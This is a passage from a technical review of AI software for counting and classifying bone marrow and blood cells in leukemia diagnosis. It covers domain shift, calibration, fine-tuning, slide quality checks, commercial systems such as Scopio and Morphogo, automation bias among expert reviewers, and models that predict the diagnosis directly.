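Matching the average feature values of new images to those of the training set goes wrong when the mix of cells changes. Suppose a feature has a value of 0 in neutrophils and 10 in lymphocytes, and the training set has equal numbers of both, so the average is 5. A new scanner adds 2 to every value. If 90% of the new cells are neutrophils and the rest are lymphocytes, their average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3. Because this is 2 below the training average, the software adds 2 to every value when it should subtract 2.

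In Sharma and Tapadiva's tests, this correction lowered macro F1 by 0.07 to 0.08 when neutrophils dominated, as they normally do in blood. The researchers got better results by averaging each predicted cell type separately and then taking the mean of those averages. In the example, that gives (2 + 12) ÷ 2 = 7, and the software correctly subtracts 2. This method raised macro F1 by 0.06 on average, a modest gain given how much the networks had lost. In marrow, the ordinary correction would be most dangerous in leukemia, because a sample with 80% blasts has an extreme mix of cells, and the software could remove some differences caused by the disease as if they came from the scanner.

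Confidence scores also need adjusting. Sharma and Tapadiva found that the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy was 0.004 on the original collection and 0.35 on the others. With a gap of 0.35, labels given with 95% confidence might be right only 60% of the time. A correction based on the original collection lowered the gap only to 0.32, while one based on labelled images from the new collection lowered it to 0.07. Hospitals therefore can't share a rule such as "review every cell below 95% confidence" without first adjusting the scores for each hospital.

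Self-supervised training on marrow reduces the number of labels developers need. Zhou and colleagues had a network reconstruct hidden parts of 83,957 unlabelled marrow cells, then trained it on 2,389 labelled ones. It classified 77.9% of the test cells correctly, compared with 66.8% for a similar network without this pretraining. But an older type of network without this pretraining reached 77.2%, a difference of about five cells out of 608. All the unlabelled cells came from the first hospital, so the study didn't test whether unlabelled images from a new hospital help.

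The strongest results come from fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the network on labelled cells from the new laboratory. When Sharma and Tapadiva fine-tuned a general-purpose network on one of their blood collections, macro F1 on that collection rose from 0.50 to 0.78. It also rose from 0.61 to 0.76 on another collection the network hadn't trained on, so about half of the improvement seems to have come from learning about blood cells in general.

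Zamora and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on their four training collections, training only about 440,000 added parameters and leaving the original 88 million unchanged. Its accuracy on the unseen collection rose from 63% to 91%, slightly above DinoBloom without fine-tuning. The difference was only five cells, which suggests that the two models did about equally well. Fine-tuning on several sources can apparently make up for a lack of specialized pretraining.

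Getting the labels is the difficult part for a hospital. A few hundred neutrophils are easy to find, but a new laboratory may need years to collect enough APL cases. Fine-tuning on the common cells alone could make the software worse at recognizing the rare ones. The laboratory would also have to test the fine-tuned software on patients whose cells it hadn't used for training.

### Rejecting bad slides

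Software can skip areas that are too thick, blurred or badly stained. Zhou and colleagues trained one network to find the region between the thick and thin parts of the smear and another to discard crowded, overstained or damaged tiles within it. The second network's decisions matched the pathologists' on 90% of the tiles tested, but all of those tiles came from the first hospital.

Saft and colleagues ran their program on 16 normal marrow smears, once on the whole slide and once on areas that people had selected. The percentage of lymphocytes was higher on the whole slide in all 16. Some slides had large areas that were diluted with blood or too poorly preserved for reliable classification. The program was trained on smears from patients without leukemia, using a single stain protocol and scanner. Even on similar smears, it gave misleading percentages when it counted cells across the whole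 slide.

Strict checks leave fewer cells to count. In the APL study, only fields that met fixed standards for focus and staining were analyzed, and the median patient had 237 usable cells. More than half the patients therefore had fewer than the 300 cells that the ICSH guidelines accept as a minimum. With 237 cells and a true blast share of 20%, the margin of error from chance alone is about 5 percentage points either way. A laboratory can scan more fields or a second smear, but some patients have only one good slide.

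A quality check also catches only the faults it was designed to detect. Norouziani and colleagues say that automated checks still need validation on blood and marrow smears, and most existing work concerns tissue. A sharp, evenly spread and well-stained smear from another hospital would pass a check for focus and staining, but the classifier could still mislabel the blasts because it had not been trained on images made with that hospital's stain and scanner.

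## How well do marketed systems count leukemia samples, and does expert review correct them?

Companies that sell marrow software can avoid part of this problem by supplying the scanner too. Scopio's X100 HT and Morphogo, a Chinese system, each combine a scanner with a classifier, so hospitals don't have to run the software on images from an unfamiliar camera. The stain, the smear and the patients still vary. Hospitals in Rome and in the Czech town of Havířov have tried the two systems on hundreds of routine samples. (Korea University's hospitals have evaluated another, the BMIA-12, according to UIMD's *Paper Works*, its maker's list of publications.)

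### Blast counts before and after correction

Zini, Marra and colleagues (2026) scanned 350 marrow smears in Rome for *Assessment of the Performance of Siemens Scopio Digital Morphology*. The smears came mostly from patients with blood cancers. Some patients were newly diagnosed, and others were in follow-up or relapse. The researchers scanned the same slides the hospital had used for its official reports, and took the hospital's microscope counts of 200 to 500 cells as the reference standard. Two hematologists had reviewed each report independently, with a third joining when they disagreed.

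The software's target is 500 cells, but it counted between 56 and 1,901. If 20% of the cells are truly blasts, a 56-cell count has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way from chance alone. After the software's count, hematologists corrected its labels on screen. The table shows how closely the software's percentages correlated with those from microscopy before and after this review.

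| Cells | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Blasts, all samples | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Blasts, samples under 5% | 0.91 | not reported |
| Blasts, samples over 5% | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Granulocytes and their precursors | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Red cell precursors | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Lymphocytes | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The third row matters most for diagnosing leukemia. Its squared correlation, which is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, rises from 35% before review to 71% after. The correlation of 0.97 for all samples is less informative because it covers very low and very high percentages together.

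Zini and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis rests mainly on correlation. They don't report the average difference between the two counts or the limits of agreement. They also don't report how many patients moved across the 5%, 10% or 20% cutoffs, so the results don't show how often the software would have changed a diagnosis, with or without review.

The correlation of 0.91 for samples under 5% is surprisingly high. If the true shares were spread evenly between 0% and 5%, two independent 500-cell counts with no classification errors would correlate at only about 0.81, because of chance differences in which cells were counted. The two counts may not have been fully independent. The paper doesn't describe hiding either result from the people producing the other, and the researchers re-examined the smear under the microscope when the results differed in a clinically important way. If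 the reviewers knew the microscope result while correcting labels, the figures after review are also too favorable.

The figures before review may understate the software's accuracy, for a different reason. The researchers compared the software's single blast gallery with a microscope total that also included blast equivalents, immature lymphoma cells and plasmablasts (early plasma cells). In a patient with APL, the microscope total included the abnormal promyelocytes, so software that correctly labeled every one a promyelocyte would still have seemed to miss nearly all the blasts.

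### Samples without a usable count

Sixteen of the 350 smears were so thick and crowded with cells that the software produced pictures but no reliable count. All 16 came from patients with leukemia or with lymphoma that had spread to the blood. In another 13 samples, all acute leukemias, the software gave a count but the hematologists could not properly review it because the cells were too crowded, out of focus or unevenly spread.

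The 16 smears the software could not count and the 13 that hematologists could not review make up only 8% of all samples, but a much larger share of the leukemia samples. The 334 smears the software could count included 104 from new or relapsed acute leukemias. If all 13 unreviewable smears were among those 104, which is likely because active leukemia packs the marrow with cells, hematologists could not check one in eight of these leukemia smears on screen. If the 16 uncountable smears also came from new or relapsed acute leukemias, 29 of 120 (24%) had no checked digital count. The real figure is probably lower because some of the 16 were lymphomas.

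The correlations for samples above and below 5% blasts leave out all 29 samples that hematologists could not review. The two groups have 147 and 174 samples, which add up to the 321 they could review. The rise from 0.59 to 0.84 is therefore a fair comparison of the same samples, but it applies only to smears with readable images. The software probably did worse on the others, and review could hardly have helped. If 24% of leukemia samples have no reviewable count, and the reviewed count puts 95% of the rest on the correct side of the 20% cutoff, the system gives a correct, checked answer for only 72% of leukemia samples.

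The 16 smears without a count are less risky for patients than the other 13, for which the software did produce a percentage. When there is no count, the laboratory can see that it needs the microscope, and Zini and colleagues note that an experienced observer can often find a readable area on such a smear. For the other 13, a laboratory in a hurry could accept the percentage, although nobody could confirm it from the pictures.

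### Leukemic promyelocytes and monocytes

Seven of the Rome patients had APL. Five had the usual form, with heavily granulated promyelocytes, and two had the microgranular variant, in which the granules are very fine. The software often split the abnormal promyelocytes among several galleries, especially in the variant. A reviewer who looked only at the percentages might have seen several modest increases instead of a single alarming increase.

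On screen, the hematologists could still recognize APL in all seven patients by the granules, Auer rods and shape of the nuclei. This is the study's best evidence for keeping an expert involved, but seven out of seven is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 59%. The paper also doesn't report whether the hematologists already knew the diagnosis, which would have made APL easier to recognize than among unlabeled smears.

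Monocytic leukemias caused similar problems. When the researchers left out 20 APL and monocytic AML samples with large discrepancies, the pre-review correlation for granulocytes rose from 0.85 to 0.90. Scopio's software has a gallery for monocytes but none for promonocytes, which count as blasts, so the reviewer has to find them and move them to the blast gallery.

### Right about the cells, wrong about the patient

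In *The utility of automated artificial intelligence‐assisted digital cytomorphology for bone marrow analysis* (2025), Starostka, Dolezilek and colleagues in Havířov tested Morphogo on 500 cells from each of 328 smears. Experts read the cells twice and agreed on a label for each from 25 categories. The software matched the experts' label for 95.4% of all cells and for 97.1% of cells in the median patient.

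But for 18 patients (5.5%), the system labeled fewer than 80% of the cells correctly, which the researchers call a critical misclassification. In the worst case, it labeled only 36% correctly.

| Diagnosis | Patients critically misclassified |
|---|---|
| Mature B-cell cancers | 9 of 43 |
| Multiple myeloma | 5 of 46 |
| AML | 3 of 16 |
| T-cell ALL | 1 of 1 |
| MDS, myeloproliferative and reactive marrows | 0 of about 210 |

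The software therefore failed in 4 of the 17 patients with AML or T-cell ALL. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is wide, from about 7% to 50%, but even the low end is above the overall failure rate.

The 18 failures are compatible with 95.4% of labels being correct because the errors were clustered. At 500 cells per smear, 4.6% wrong labels is about 7,500 errors, an average of 23 per patient. Each of the 18 patients had more than 100, so together they account for at least about a quarter of all the errors.

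Errors are likely to cluster in leukemia samples because a patient's leukemic cells often share the same odd appearance. If the software mislabels one, it will probably mislabel most of the others. Normal cells look much the same from patient to patient, and developers have plenty of them for training. Healthy or reactive marrow, which made up 41% of this test set, therefore raises the average without making the software any better at classifying leukemic cells. Starostka and colleagues point out that fewer than 30% of the samples in an earlier Chinese study of Morphogo were cancers, compared with 59% of theirs.

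Most mistakes were between similar-looking cell types that networks trained on the Munich images also misclassify. Morphogo labeled small myeloblasts and lymphoblasts as lymphocytes, and granular monoblasts as promyelocytes. The most common mistake was between blasts and atypical lymphocytes. Many of the lymphoma cells had fine chromatin or a visible nucleolus, and the software labeled them as blasts, so a lymphoma could be mistaken for an acute leukemia.

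The 5.5% is not a misdiagnosis rate, because the 80% limit applies to the share of cells labeled correctly and ignores the blast cutoffs. If 90% of a patient's marrow cells are blasts and the software mislabels a quarter of them, the error counts as critical, although the report would still show 67% blasts and an obvious AML. If a patient has 15% blasts and the software labels them all as lymphocytes but makes no other mistake, it still labels 85% of the cells correctly. This error does not count as critical, even though the report would show no blasts. An MDS marrow has under 20% blasts, so missing all of them could not by itself bring a patient below the limit. The absence of critical errors in MDS is therefore weak evidence that the software counts blasts well in that disease.

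### Where the missed blasts are

Expert review is supposed to catch these mistakes, but whether it does depends on which galleries the reviewer opens. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence-Based Bone Marrow Cell Analysis System*, He, He and colleagues (2025) used Morphogo on smears from 210 children in Harbin, 39 of whom had acute leukemia. They report how the software classified each of 99,100 cells and how hematologists classified the same cells after review, so readers can work out which mistakes a reviewer would find in each gallery.

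The software labeled 10,360 cells as blasts, and 9,878 of these were correct, for a precision of 95%. But the hematologists found 16,191 blasts, so the software's recall was 61%. (The paper's summary scores give a sensitivity of 87.4% for blasts, which doesn't match these counts.) By the count-bias formula, software with these error rates would report a true blast share of 20% as about 13%.

Of the 6,313 missed blasts, 3,022 were in the promyelocyte gallery, where they outnumbered the real promyelocytes. Another 2,419 were among the lymphocytes, 234 among the red cell precursors and 139 among the plasma cells. The next table shows what a reviewer would gain by opening more galleries and correcting every blast error in them. The second column gives the work scaled to a 500-cell sample.

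| Galleries checked | Cells to look at, per 500 | Share of all blasts found | Reported blast share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61% | 10.5% |
| Blasts | 52 | 61% | 10.0% |
| Blasts and promyelocytes | 85 | 80% | 13.0% |
| Blasts, promyelocytes and lymphocytes | 182 | 95% | 15.5% |
| All | 500 | 100% | 16.3% |

Checking only the blast gallery makes the blast count slightly less accurate, because it removes the few false blasts that had offset some of the missed ones. Reviewers can find missed blasts quickly in the promyelocyte gallery, which is small and almost half blasts. The lymphocyte gallery takes much more work, because it holds nearly 100 cells per 500-cell sample and only one in eight is a blast.

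These are totals over all the children. In a single child with ALL, nearly all the missed blasts might be in the lymphocyte gallery. That could make the error easier to catch, because an expert would probably notice a whole page of identical, slightly odd "lymphocytes". The hardest errors to catch are moderate ones, such as 30 blasts among 150 lymphocytes in a patient whose blast count is close to a cutoff.

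The true recall may also be lower than 61%. The hematologists started from the software's labels, so any blast they left among the lymphocytes counted as a correctly labeled lymphocyte.

### Accepting a wrong label

Automation bias is the habit of trusting a machine's suggestion too readily. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person accepts a wrong suggestion, such as a hematologist confirming a cell the system mislabeled as a blast. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as can happen when a hematologist never opens the lymphocyte gallery.

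Nobody seems to have measured automation bias on marrow smears, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues measured it in 28 pathology experts looking at tissue (*Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026). The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a program's estimate on the screen. They had limited time for half of the images in each round.

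The program improved the experts' estimates overall. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right without the program gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong suggestion. Earlier research in other medical specialties had found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the errors larger. Experts with more experience relied less on the program, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor sign that the review was careful.

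The experiment also measured anchoring, the pull that a number exerts on a person's own estimate. Researchers often express it as the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the program's estimate had almost as much influence as the expert's own. Suppose a hematologist would have put a patient's blasts at 24%, but the software shows 14%. With equal weights, the final figure is 19%, which changes the diagnosis from AML to MDS under the WHO scheme unless the patient has a defining genetic abnormality.

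If a reviewer's count and the software's are equally good and their errors are independent, averaging them gives a better estimate than either. But software that regularly misses blasts counts too few of them, and averaging only halves that error.

Estimating a percentage at a glance also differs from sorting cells one by one. The closest experiment to marrow review, *Artificial intelligence of digital morphology analyzers improves the efficiency* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2023), used peripheral blood. Ten laboratory technologists classified white cells from 102 patients, 13 of whom had acute leukemia. Two senior specialists had labeled every cell before the software did, so its labels could not have influenced the reference standard.

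| Peripheral blood | Junior staff, without software | Junior staff, with software | Intermediate staff, without software | Intermediate staff, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blasts, recall | 65% | 80% | 78% | 87% |
| Blasts, precision | 91% | 99% | 92% | 98% |
| Abnormal lymphocytes, recall | 42% | 47% | 39% | 55% |
| Abnormal lymphocytes, precision | 48% | 46% | 37% | 72% |

Junior and intermediate technologists both found more blasts with the software's labels than without them, which is evidence for supervised use, at least in blood. The junior technologists still missed one blast in five and the intermediate ones one in eight, though almost all of the cells they called blasts were correct. The remaining errors were mostly missed blasts, as with Morphogo in marrow.

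The software identified abnormal lymphocytes poorly and easily confused them with small blasts. On these cells, the intermediate technologists improved considerably, but the junior technologists' recall rose only a little and their precision fell slightly.

The order of the experiment may have exaggerated the software's benefit. The technologists all worked with the software first and without it second, and the second round took nearly eight hours per person, so tiredness could have lowered those scores. But they had already seen the cells once, which should have helped them the second time.

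With the software, the average time per smear fell from 270 seconds to 55. That is about a quarter of a second per cell, too short to examine each one, so the technologists must have scanned whole pages of cells for anything out of place. This works well if a misclassified cell stands out from its neighbors, but a small lymphoblast in a page of lymphocytes may not.

Hiding the software's labels from reviewers prevents anchoring. In *Evaluating AI in leukocyte classification* (2026), 15 laboratory physicians sorted white cells after the researchers had removed the labels. This is a good way to compare people with software, but in routine work it would lose most of the time the software saves. A laboratory could hide the labels for a random sample of patients and compare the two results.

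Sending only some samples for careful review carries the same risk. Alwahaibi and Alwahaibi suggest that laboratories could sign out concordant cases faster. But if the software labels the blasts as lymphocytes, its count shows no excess of blasts, and the sample could be signed out faster unless another result looked wrong.

### Making people sort every cell

In *Development of Machine‐Assisted, Human‐Centred Bone Marrow Cell Classification*, Ogata, Mochimaru and colleagues (2025) in Tokyo use the computer only to photograph marrow cells and sort them roughly. Their CellaVision analyzer was built for peripheral blood, and its program has no categories for many marrow cells. The researchers added empty folders for the stages of red cell development, immature monocytes and promonocytes. One expert drags the pictures into the right folders on a large screen, and a second checks the result.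 CellaVision has since introduced an application designed for marrow, which received its European CE mark in December 2025, according to LabMedica's *AI Powered Digital Workflow Standardizes Bone Marrow Aspirate Morphology*.

Because the first sort is visibly incomplete, the experts can't simply accept it. That probably reduces automation bias, though Ogata and colleagues didn't test this. The experts miss out on most of the labor savings a better classifier would provide, but working on a screen still lets them enlarge cells, compare two types side by side, stop and resume, and show a colleague exactly which cells they counted.

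Over three and a half years, the group completed a digital count for 657 of 683 marrow samples. The other 26 had clotted. They then compared digital counts with 500-cell microscope counts in 100 samples from patients with MDS, including some whose disease had become leukemia. The digital blast percentage averaged 0.84 points lower, with limits of agreement from 4.5 points below the microscope count to 2.8 above. That range is about as wide as chance alone would produce between two perfect 500-cell counts at 10% blasts.

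The two methods put 86 of the 100 patients in the same blast category and the other 14 in neighboring ones. In 11 of these 14, the digital count gave the lower category, which fits its slightly lower average. But the same two experts made both counts, and they had developed the digital method.

Seven specialists who had never used the method did less well. Each counted five or six samples remotely on screen and again under a microscope, without knowing which slide matched which set of pictures. Applying the cutoffs of 5%, 10% and 20% to their published results puts the two counts in the same category for only 23 of 37 samples. Ogata and colleagues had chosen samples with a wide range of blast percentages, which may have made this test harder. They describe the results as acceptable for most samples.

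In four samples, the specialists' digital and microscope counts differed by more than five percentage points and gave different diagnoses. The digital count was closer to the Tokyo experts' result in three of them. For one patient, a specialist counted 24.7% blasts on screen, which indicates leukemia, and 5.5% under the microscope, which indicates an early stage of MDS. The Tokyo experts had found 23.5% and 21.7%.

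The method requires technicians to mix the marrow with an anticoagulant and stain it within an hour, because the cells change shape. In one patient, the bulges on the surface of megakaryoblasts were clear under the microscope but hard to see in the pictures. The group still uses the microscope to look for dysplasia and rare cells. It hasn't shown that the method works for diseases other than MDS and the conditions doctors need to distinguish from it.

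### The case for supervised use now

Zini and colleagues and Starostka and colleagues both consider the software useful already, but think an expert should supervise it. Part of their case is convincing. In Rome, expert review brought the software's blast counts much closer to counts made by microscope, and the wide scan showed between one and seven megakaryocytes in 32 samples where the microscope report had described them as apparently absent. A saved image also lets a distant colleague give a second opinion without waiting for the slide.

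Morphogo could save a lot of time. For children with acute leukemia, He and colleagues report that the manual count and its final check took about 56 minutes, compared with about 19 using Morphogo. The software took nearly 11 of those 19 minutes and the final review about 8, which leaves only about a second per cell if the reviewer looks at all of them. A reviewer who searched the other galleries for missed blasts would save less time.

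The weaker part of the case is Starostka and colleagues' claim that expert supervision can effectively deal with any harm from the software's mistakes. They know about the 18 misclassified patients because experts read the cells carefully for a study. They did not test whether a hematologist with a day's worth of samples would have noticed the same errors. When they compared the microscope's percentages with the expert-checked digital ones, the blast counts differed most in the group with acute leukemia and chronic myelomonocytic leukemia, a related cancer of the monocyte line. They attribute much of the difference to how people choose an area of the smear, and argue that the software's fixed procedure is more reliable. A fixed procedure is more repeatable, but it could choose a diluted area every time.

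None of these marrow studies compared hematologists with and without the software against an independent diagnosis. The evidence supports using the software's count as a first draft if the reviewer searches the blast, promyelocyte and lymphocyte galleries, rather than glancing only at the blasts, and goes back to the microscope when the images are poor.

Such a review also requires someone who can do the count without the software. Ogata and colleagues warn that this skill takes long training and is becoming less common in some regions, and that many young hematologists in the United States no longer examine marrow smears. Laboratories without such experts have the most to gain from automated counting, but they are also the least able to notice when the software has labeled blasts as lymphocytes.

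## Can software predict the diagnosis directly from the smear?

A laboratory without a hematologist has nobody to correct the software's cell labels, so it might prefer a program that names the disease directly. Developers have tried this in two ways. Some programs count the blasts and apply a threshold, as a hematologist would. Others use a network trained on each patient's images and final diagnosis, which learns whatever features distinguish one disease from another.

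A hematologist can reinterpret a blast count if the cutoffs change. A network trained on diagnoses can use features that the count leaves out, such as the shape of the nuclei, but nobody can read its rule directly. The rule also depends on the classification doctors used to make those diagnoses, so a network trained on diagnoses from before 2022 reflects definitions of AML that have since changed.

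### Counting blasts with a $150 attachment

Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-powered self-driving microscope for low-cost acute leukemia detection*, based the diagnosis on a count of blasts. Their device, ALLocate, consists of two motors and 3D-printed parts that turn the stage knobs of an ordinary microscope. It costs about $150 without the microscope, whereas a slide scanner can cost $300,000. One network picks the readable areas, and a second finds each cell and labels it as a blast or a normal cell. After at least 500 cells have been counted, the smear is classified as normal if 5% or less of them are blasts and as AML if 20% or more are.

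The researchers trained the networks on scanned slides from UCSF. They then tested the whole device on 165 glass marrow slides, one per patient, from UCSF and Memorial Sloan Kettering.

| Hospital | AML smears classified correctly | Normal smears classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| UCSF | 17 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Memorial Sloan Kettering | 53 of 56 | 58 of 73 |
| Both | 70 of 74 (95%) | 76 of 91 (84%) |

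ALLocate found AML equally well at both hospitals, but it made all 15 of its errors on normal smears in New York. In normal marrow, it measured an average blast share of 0.4% at UCSF and 4.0% in New York, just under the cutoff. Yan and colleagues attribute this to differences in slide preparation, imaging and workflow. The patients differed too, so the test can't separate these causes.

The reported AUC is close to 1 despite the 15 errors because AUC measures only how the software ranks the smears, and nearly all the AML smears ranked above the normal ones. A higher cutoff in New York would have removed many of the errors. A new hospital would have to set the cutoff with its own slides before using the device on patients.

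Every patient in the test had either AML or normal marrow, so none belonged between the two cutoffs, where most difficult diagnoses fall. A patient with MDS and 12% blasts would get neither answer. The test also had no separate group with reactive marrow, which looks abnormal because of an infection, a drug or another cause that isn't cancer, but Yan and colleagues noticed that ALLocate sometimes mistook immature granulocytes for blasts in such marrow. ALLocate has only two cell labels, so it can't identify APL or tell AML from ALL. A person also has to keep the image in focus, because the motors don't turn the focus knob.

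### From cell counts to three childhood leukemias

A program can also learn a rule from the cell counts instead of using a fixed cutoff. Höfener and colleagues did this for children with ALL, AML or chronic myeloid leukemia (CML), a slower disease in which the marrow fills with maturing granulocytes. Their public data set links each child's smears to the diagnosis and laboratory results, so other teams can test every step from finding the cells to identifying the leukemia. To predict the diagnosis, they fed the percentage of each cell type into gradient boosting, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

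Only 129 of the 246 children had all the data needed for a fair comparison, and 32 of them formed the test set.

| Information given to the program | Average F1 over the three leukemias | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Software's cell counts | 0.90 | 0.75–0.97 |
| Hospital's manual counts | 0.88 | 0.70–0.97 |
| 18 laboratory values | 0.63 | 0.50–0.83 |

The software's counts worked about as well as the manual ones, even though its average F1 for labelling the 33 cell types was only 0.58. Many labelling errors don't affect the diagnosis, because a marrow full of lymphoblasts looks very different from one full of maturing granulocytes. Adding the laboratory values to the counts didn't change which children the program misclassified.

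The test set was small, so the results are very uncertain, especially for AML, where the confidence interval for F1 runs from 0.40 to 1.00. All the children had leukemia, so the program only had to decide which kind, and it wasn't tested on children without the disease. It also doesn't predict the 21 subtypes in the data set, because several had too few patients, although Höfener and colleagues name APL as a subtype that doctors need to distinguish.

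### How a network learns from whole patients

Methods that predict a diagnosis for the whole patient usually use multiple instance learning. *Morphology-based cytogenetic risk prediction in multiple myeloma from bone marrow smears* (2026) describes this as a labelled bag of unlabelled items. The bag is the patient, the items are cells or small areas of the smear, and the label is the diagnosis.

First, a network called an encoder turns each cell picture into a list of numbers. DinoBloom, for example, can produce 768 numbers per cell. Cells that look alike get similar lists, but the lists don't include the cell type.

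The program then has to combine hundreds of these lists into one summary of the patient. A simple average would work if the disease affected most cells, but it would nearly hide ten abnormal cells among 500. Many programs therefore use attention, which gives each cell a weight. In the basic version, a small network gives cell i a score sᵢ, and the program calculates

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

z = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ

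Here hᵢ is the cell's list of numbers, aᵢ is its weight, and z is the summary of the patient. The weights add up to 1. Suppose 10 of 500 cells are blasts with a score of 3 and the others have a score of 0. Since exp(3) is about 20, the blasts get a combined weight of 200 ÷ (200 + 490), or 29%, although they are only 2% of the cells.

Finally, a classifier turns the summary into a probability for each disease. During training, the program compares these probabilities with the patient's diagnosis and adjusts the classifier, the attention scores and sometimes the encoder to reduce the error. It receives no labels showing which cells are blasts, but it should learn to give blasts high scores if they help predict the diagnosis.

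Singi and colleagues tested this approach on peripheral blood against programs that received only cell counts. Their whole-patient model did better than the count-only programs when it used DeepHeme, an encoder trained on marrow cells. With an encoder trained on everyday photographs, the whole-patient models did worse than the count-only programs. The approach therefore helps only if the encoder captures meaningful differences between blood cells.

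With DeepHeme, the model also recognized 75% of acute leukemias in patients whose blood contained at most 1% blasts. A blast threshold would miss nearly all of these. The model must have used features of the other cells, but these could be general signs of damaged marrow or after-effects of treatment.

### AML and MDS in Dresden

A group in Dresden has published the longest series of diagnosis predictors for marrow smears. In *Deep learning detects acute myeloid leukemia and predicts NPM1 mutation status*, Eckardt, Middeke and colleagues (2021) started with 1,251 AML patients and 236 healthy marrow donors. Hematologists chose and photographed one area of each smear, and these areas contained a median of about 170 cells.

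The AML model combined the two routes. Separate networks estimated features such as the share of myeloblasts and the presence of Auer rods, and another network combined the results. The model correctly classified 223 of 251 AML patients and 43 of 48 healthy donors. When the researchers tried to predict the disease from single cells, the AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. That makes sense because AML patients also have normal cells, and healthy donors also have a few blasts.

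The model missed 28 of 251 AML patients, which is a weak result for distinguishing AML from healthy marrow. The median patient had about 60% blasts, and healthy marrow has under 5%, so a careful manual count would have identified nearly all of them. The model was useful mainly as a first demonstration.

In *Image-based explainable artificial intelligence accurately identifies myelodysplastic neoplasms*, published in December 2025, the Dresden group dropped the cell labels and trained networks on marrow images labelled only with the diagnosis. The images came from 463 patients with MDS, 1,301 with AML and 236 donors. The researchers used a separate network for each comparison.

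| Comparison | AUC |
|---|---|
| MDS or healthy donor | 0.97 |
| MDS or AML | 0.99 |
| MDS with increased blasts or MDS without | 0.87 |
| MDS with increased blasts or AML | 0.85 |
| MDS with 5–9% blasts or MDS with 10–19% | 0.80 |

The first two results are excellent, and recognizing MDS from a few photographs is much harder than recognizing a marrow full of blasts. But the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.85 when the MDS patients had increased blasts, which makes their marrow closest to AML. Hematologists also find these cases difficult, and a second opinion would be most useful for them.

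For the external test, the researchers compared smears from 50 MDS patients in Munich with smears from AML patients and donors in their own collection. The networks separated the groups well, with an AUC of 0.98 in both comparisons. However, using outside smears only for MDS made the test less demanding, because a network that labeled every unfamiliar-looking image as MDS would also have identified all 50 patients.

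### Healthy donors and reactive marrow

Doctors rarely take marrow from healthy people except for donation. They take it from patients with unexplained anemia, fever, low platelets or abnormal cells in the blood. Many of these patients do not have cancer, but their marrow is seldom normal. Comparing leukemia patients with healthy donors therefore tests the software on a distinction that hospitals rarely need to make.

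Donors also differ from patients in ways that have nothing to do with leukemia. In the first Dresden study, their median age was 31, compared with 57 for the AML patients. Marrow changes with age, and Eckardt and colleagues warn that a network could detect these differences. All the donors had given marrow in Dresden, while the AML patients came from trials and a registry covering many hospitals. A network could therefore have scored well by recognizing young marrow or slides from Dresden instead of leukemia.

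Reactive marrow is a harder test because it can show the same signs as leukemia or MDS. Vitamin B12 deficiency can make the precursors of red cells and neutrophils look dysplastic. An infection can fill the marrow with immature granulocytes, and so can G-CSF, a drug that stimulates their growth. Both Dresden papers say that such cases still need to be added, and the 2025 paper also mentions inherited syndromes and damage from drugs and toxins.

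A few studies of peripheral blood used harder controls. *A novel automated image analysis system using deep convolutional neural networks* (2019) compared MDS with aplastic anemia, a noncancerous marrow failure that also causes low blood counts. This comparison was useful because doctors often have to choose between the two diagnoses. The system found 96% of the MDS cases and mislabelled no patients with aplastic anemia.

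Singi and colleagues used patients with normal marrow reports as controls instead of healthy volunteers. In their validation set, the program wrongly flagged four of these patients as having acute leukemia. Two had had leukemia before but had no detectable disease, and one had recently received G-CSF. The fourth had a history of AML and a swollen lymph node. A biopsy of the node showed AML, and a second marrow sample three weeks after the first contained 80% blasts. The program may have detected the relapse before doctors could confirm it. It may also have detected signs of previous treatment, as it seems to have done in the first two cases.

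### cAItomorph: eight diagnoses from peripheral blood

The clearest measurement of the difference between healthy and reactive controls also comes from peripheral blood. *AI-based hematological malignancy prediction from peripheral blood smears* (Dasdelen, Kukuljan and colleagues, 2026) describes cAItomorph, a model trained on smears from patients at the Munich Leukemia Laboratory. It encodes about 500 white cells per patient with DinoBloom, combines them with a transformer (a network that uses attention to compare them), and gives probabilities for eight categories. The correct diagnoses came from the patients' marrow, genetic tests and flow cytometry.

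The program chose the right category for 72% of the 409 people in the test set. The figure for healthy donors comes from an earlier version of the paper, *Transformer-Based Hematological Malignancy Prediction from Peripheral Blood Smears in a Real-World Cohort* (2025).

| Category | People in test set | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy donors | 99 | 98% |
| Myeloproliferative neoplasms (too many mature blood cells) | 48 | 85% |
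| Plasma cell cancers | 57 | 77% |
| Acute leukemia | 46 | 74% |
| MDS | 38 | 71% |
| Overlap of MDS and myeloproliferative neoplasms | 22 | 50% |
| Reactive changes | 42 | 45% |
| Lymphoma | 57 | 40% |

Without the donors, accuracy drops from 72% to about 64%. The program labelled nearly every donor correctly but fewer than half of the patients with reactive changes, although neither group had cancer.

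cAItomorph also adds up the probabilities of all the cancers and recommends a marrow sample if the total is above 50%. It flagged all 46 acute leukemias this way, which is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 92%. Its sensitivity for all cancers was 94% and its specificity 83%. That specificity means about 24 false alarms among the 141 people without cancer. Since the program labelled 97 of the 99 donors as healthy, at least 22 of the false alarms must have come from the 42 patients with reactive changes. For these patients, the specificity was below 50%.

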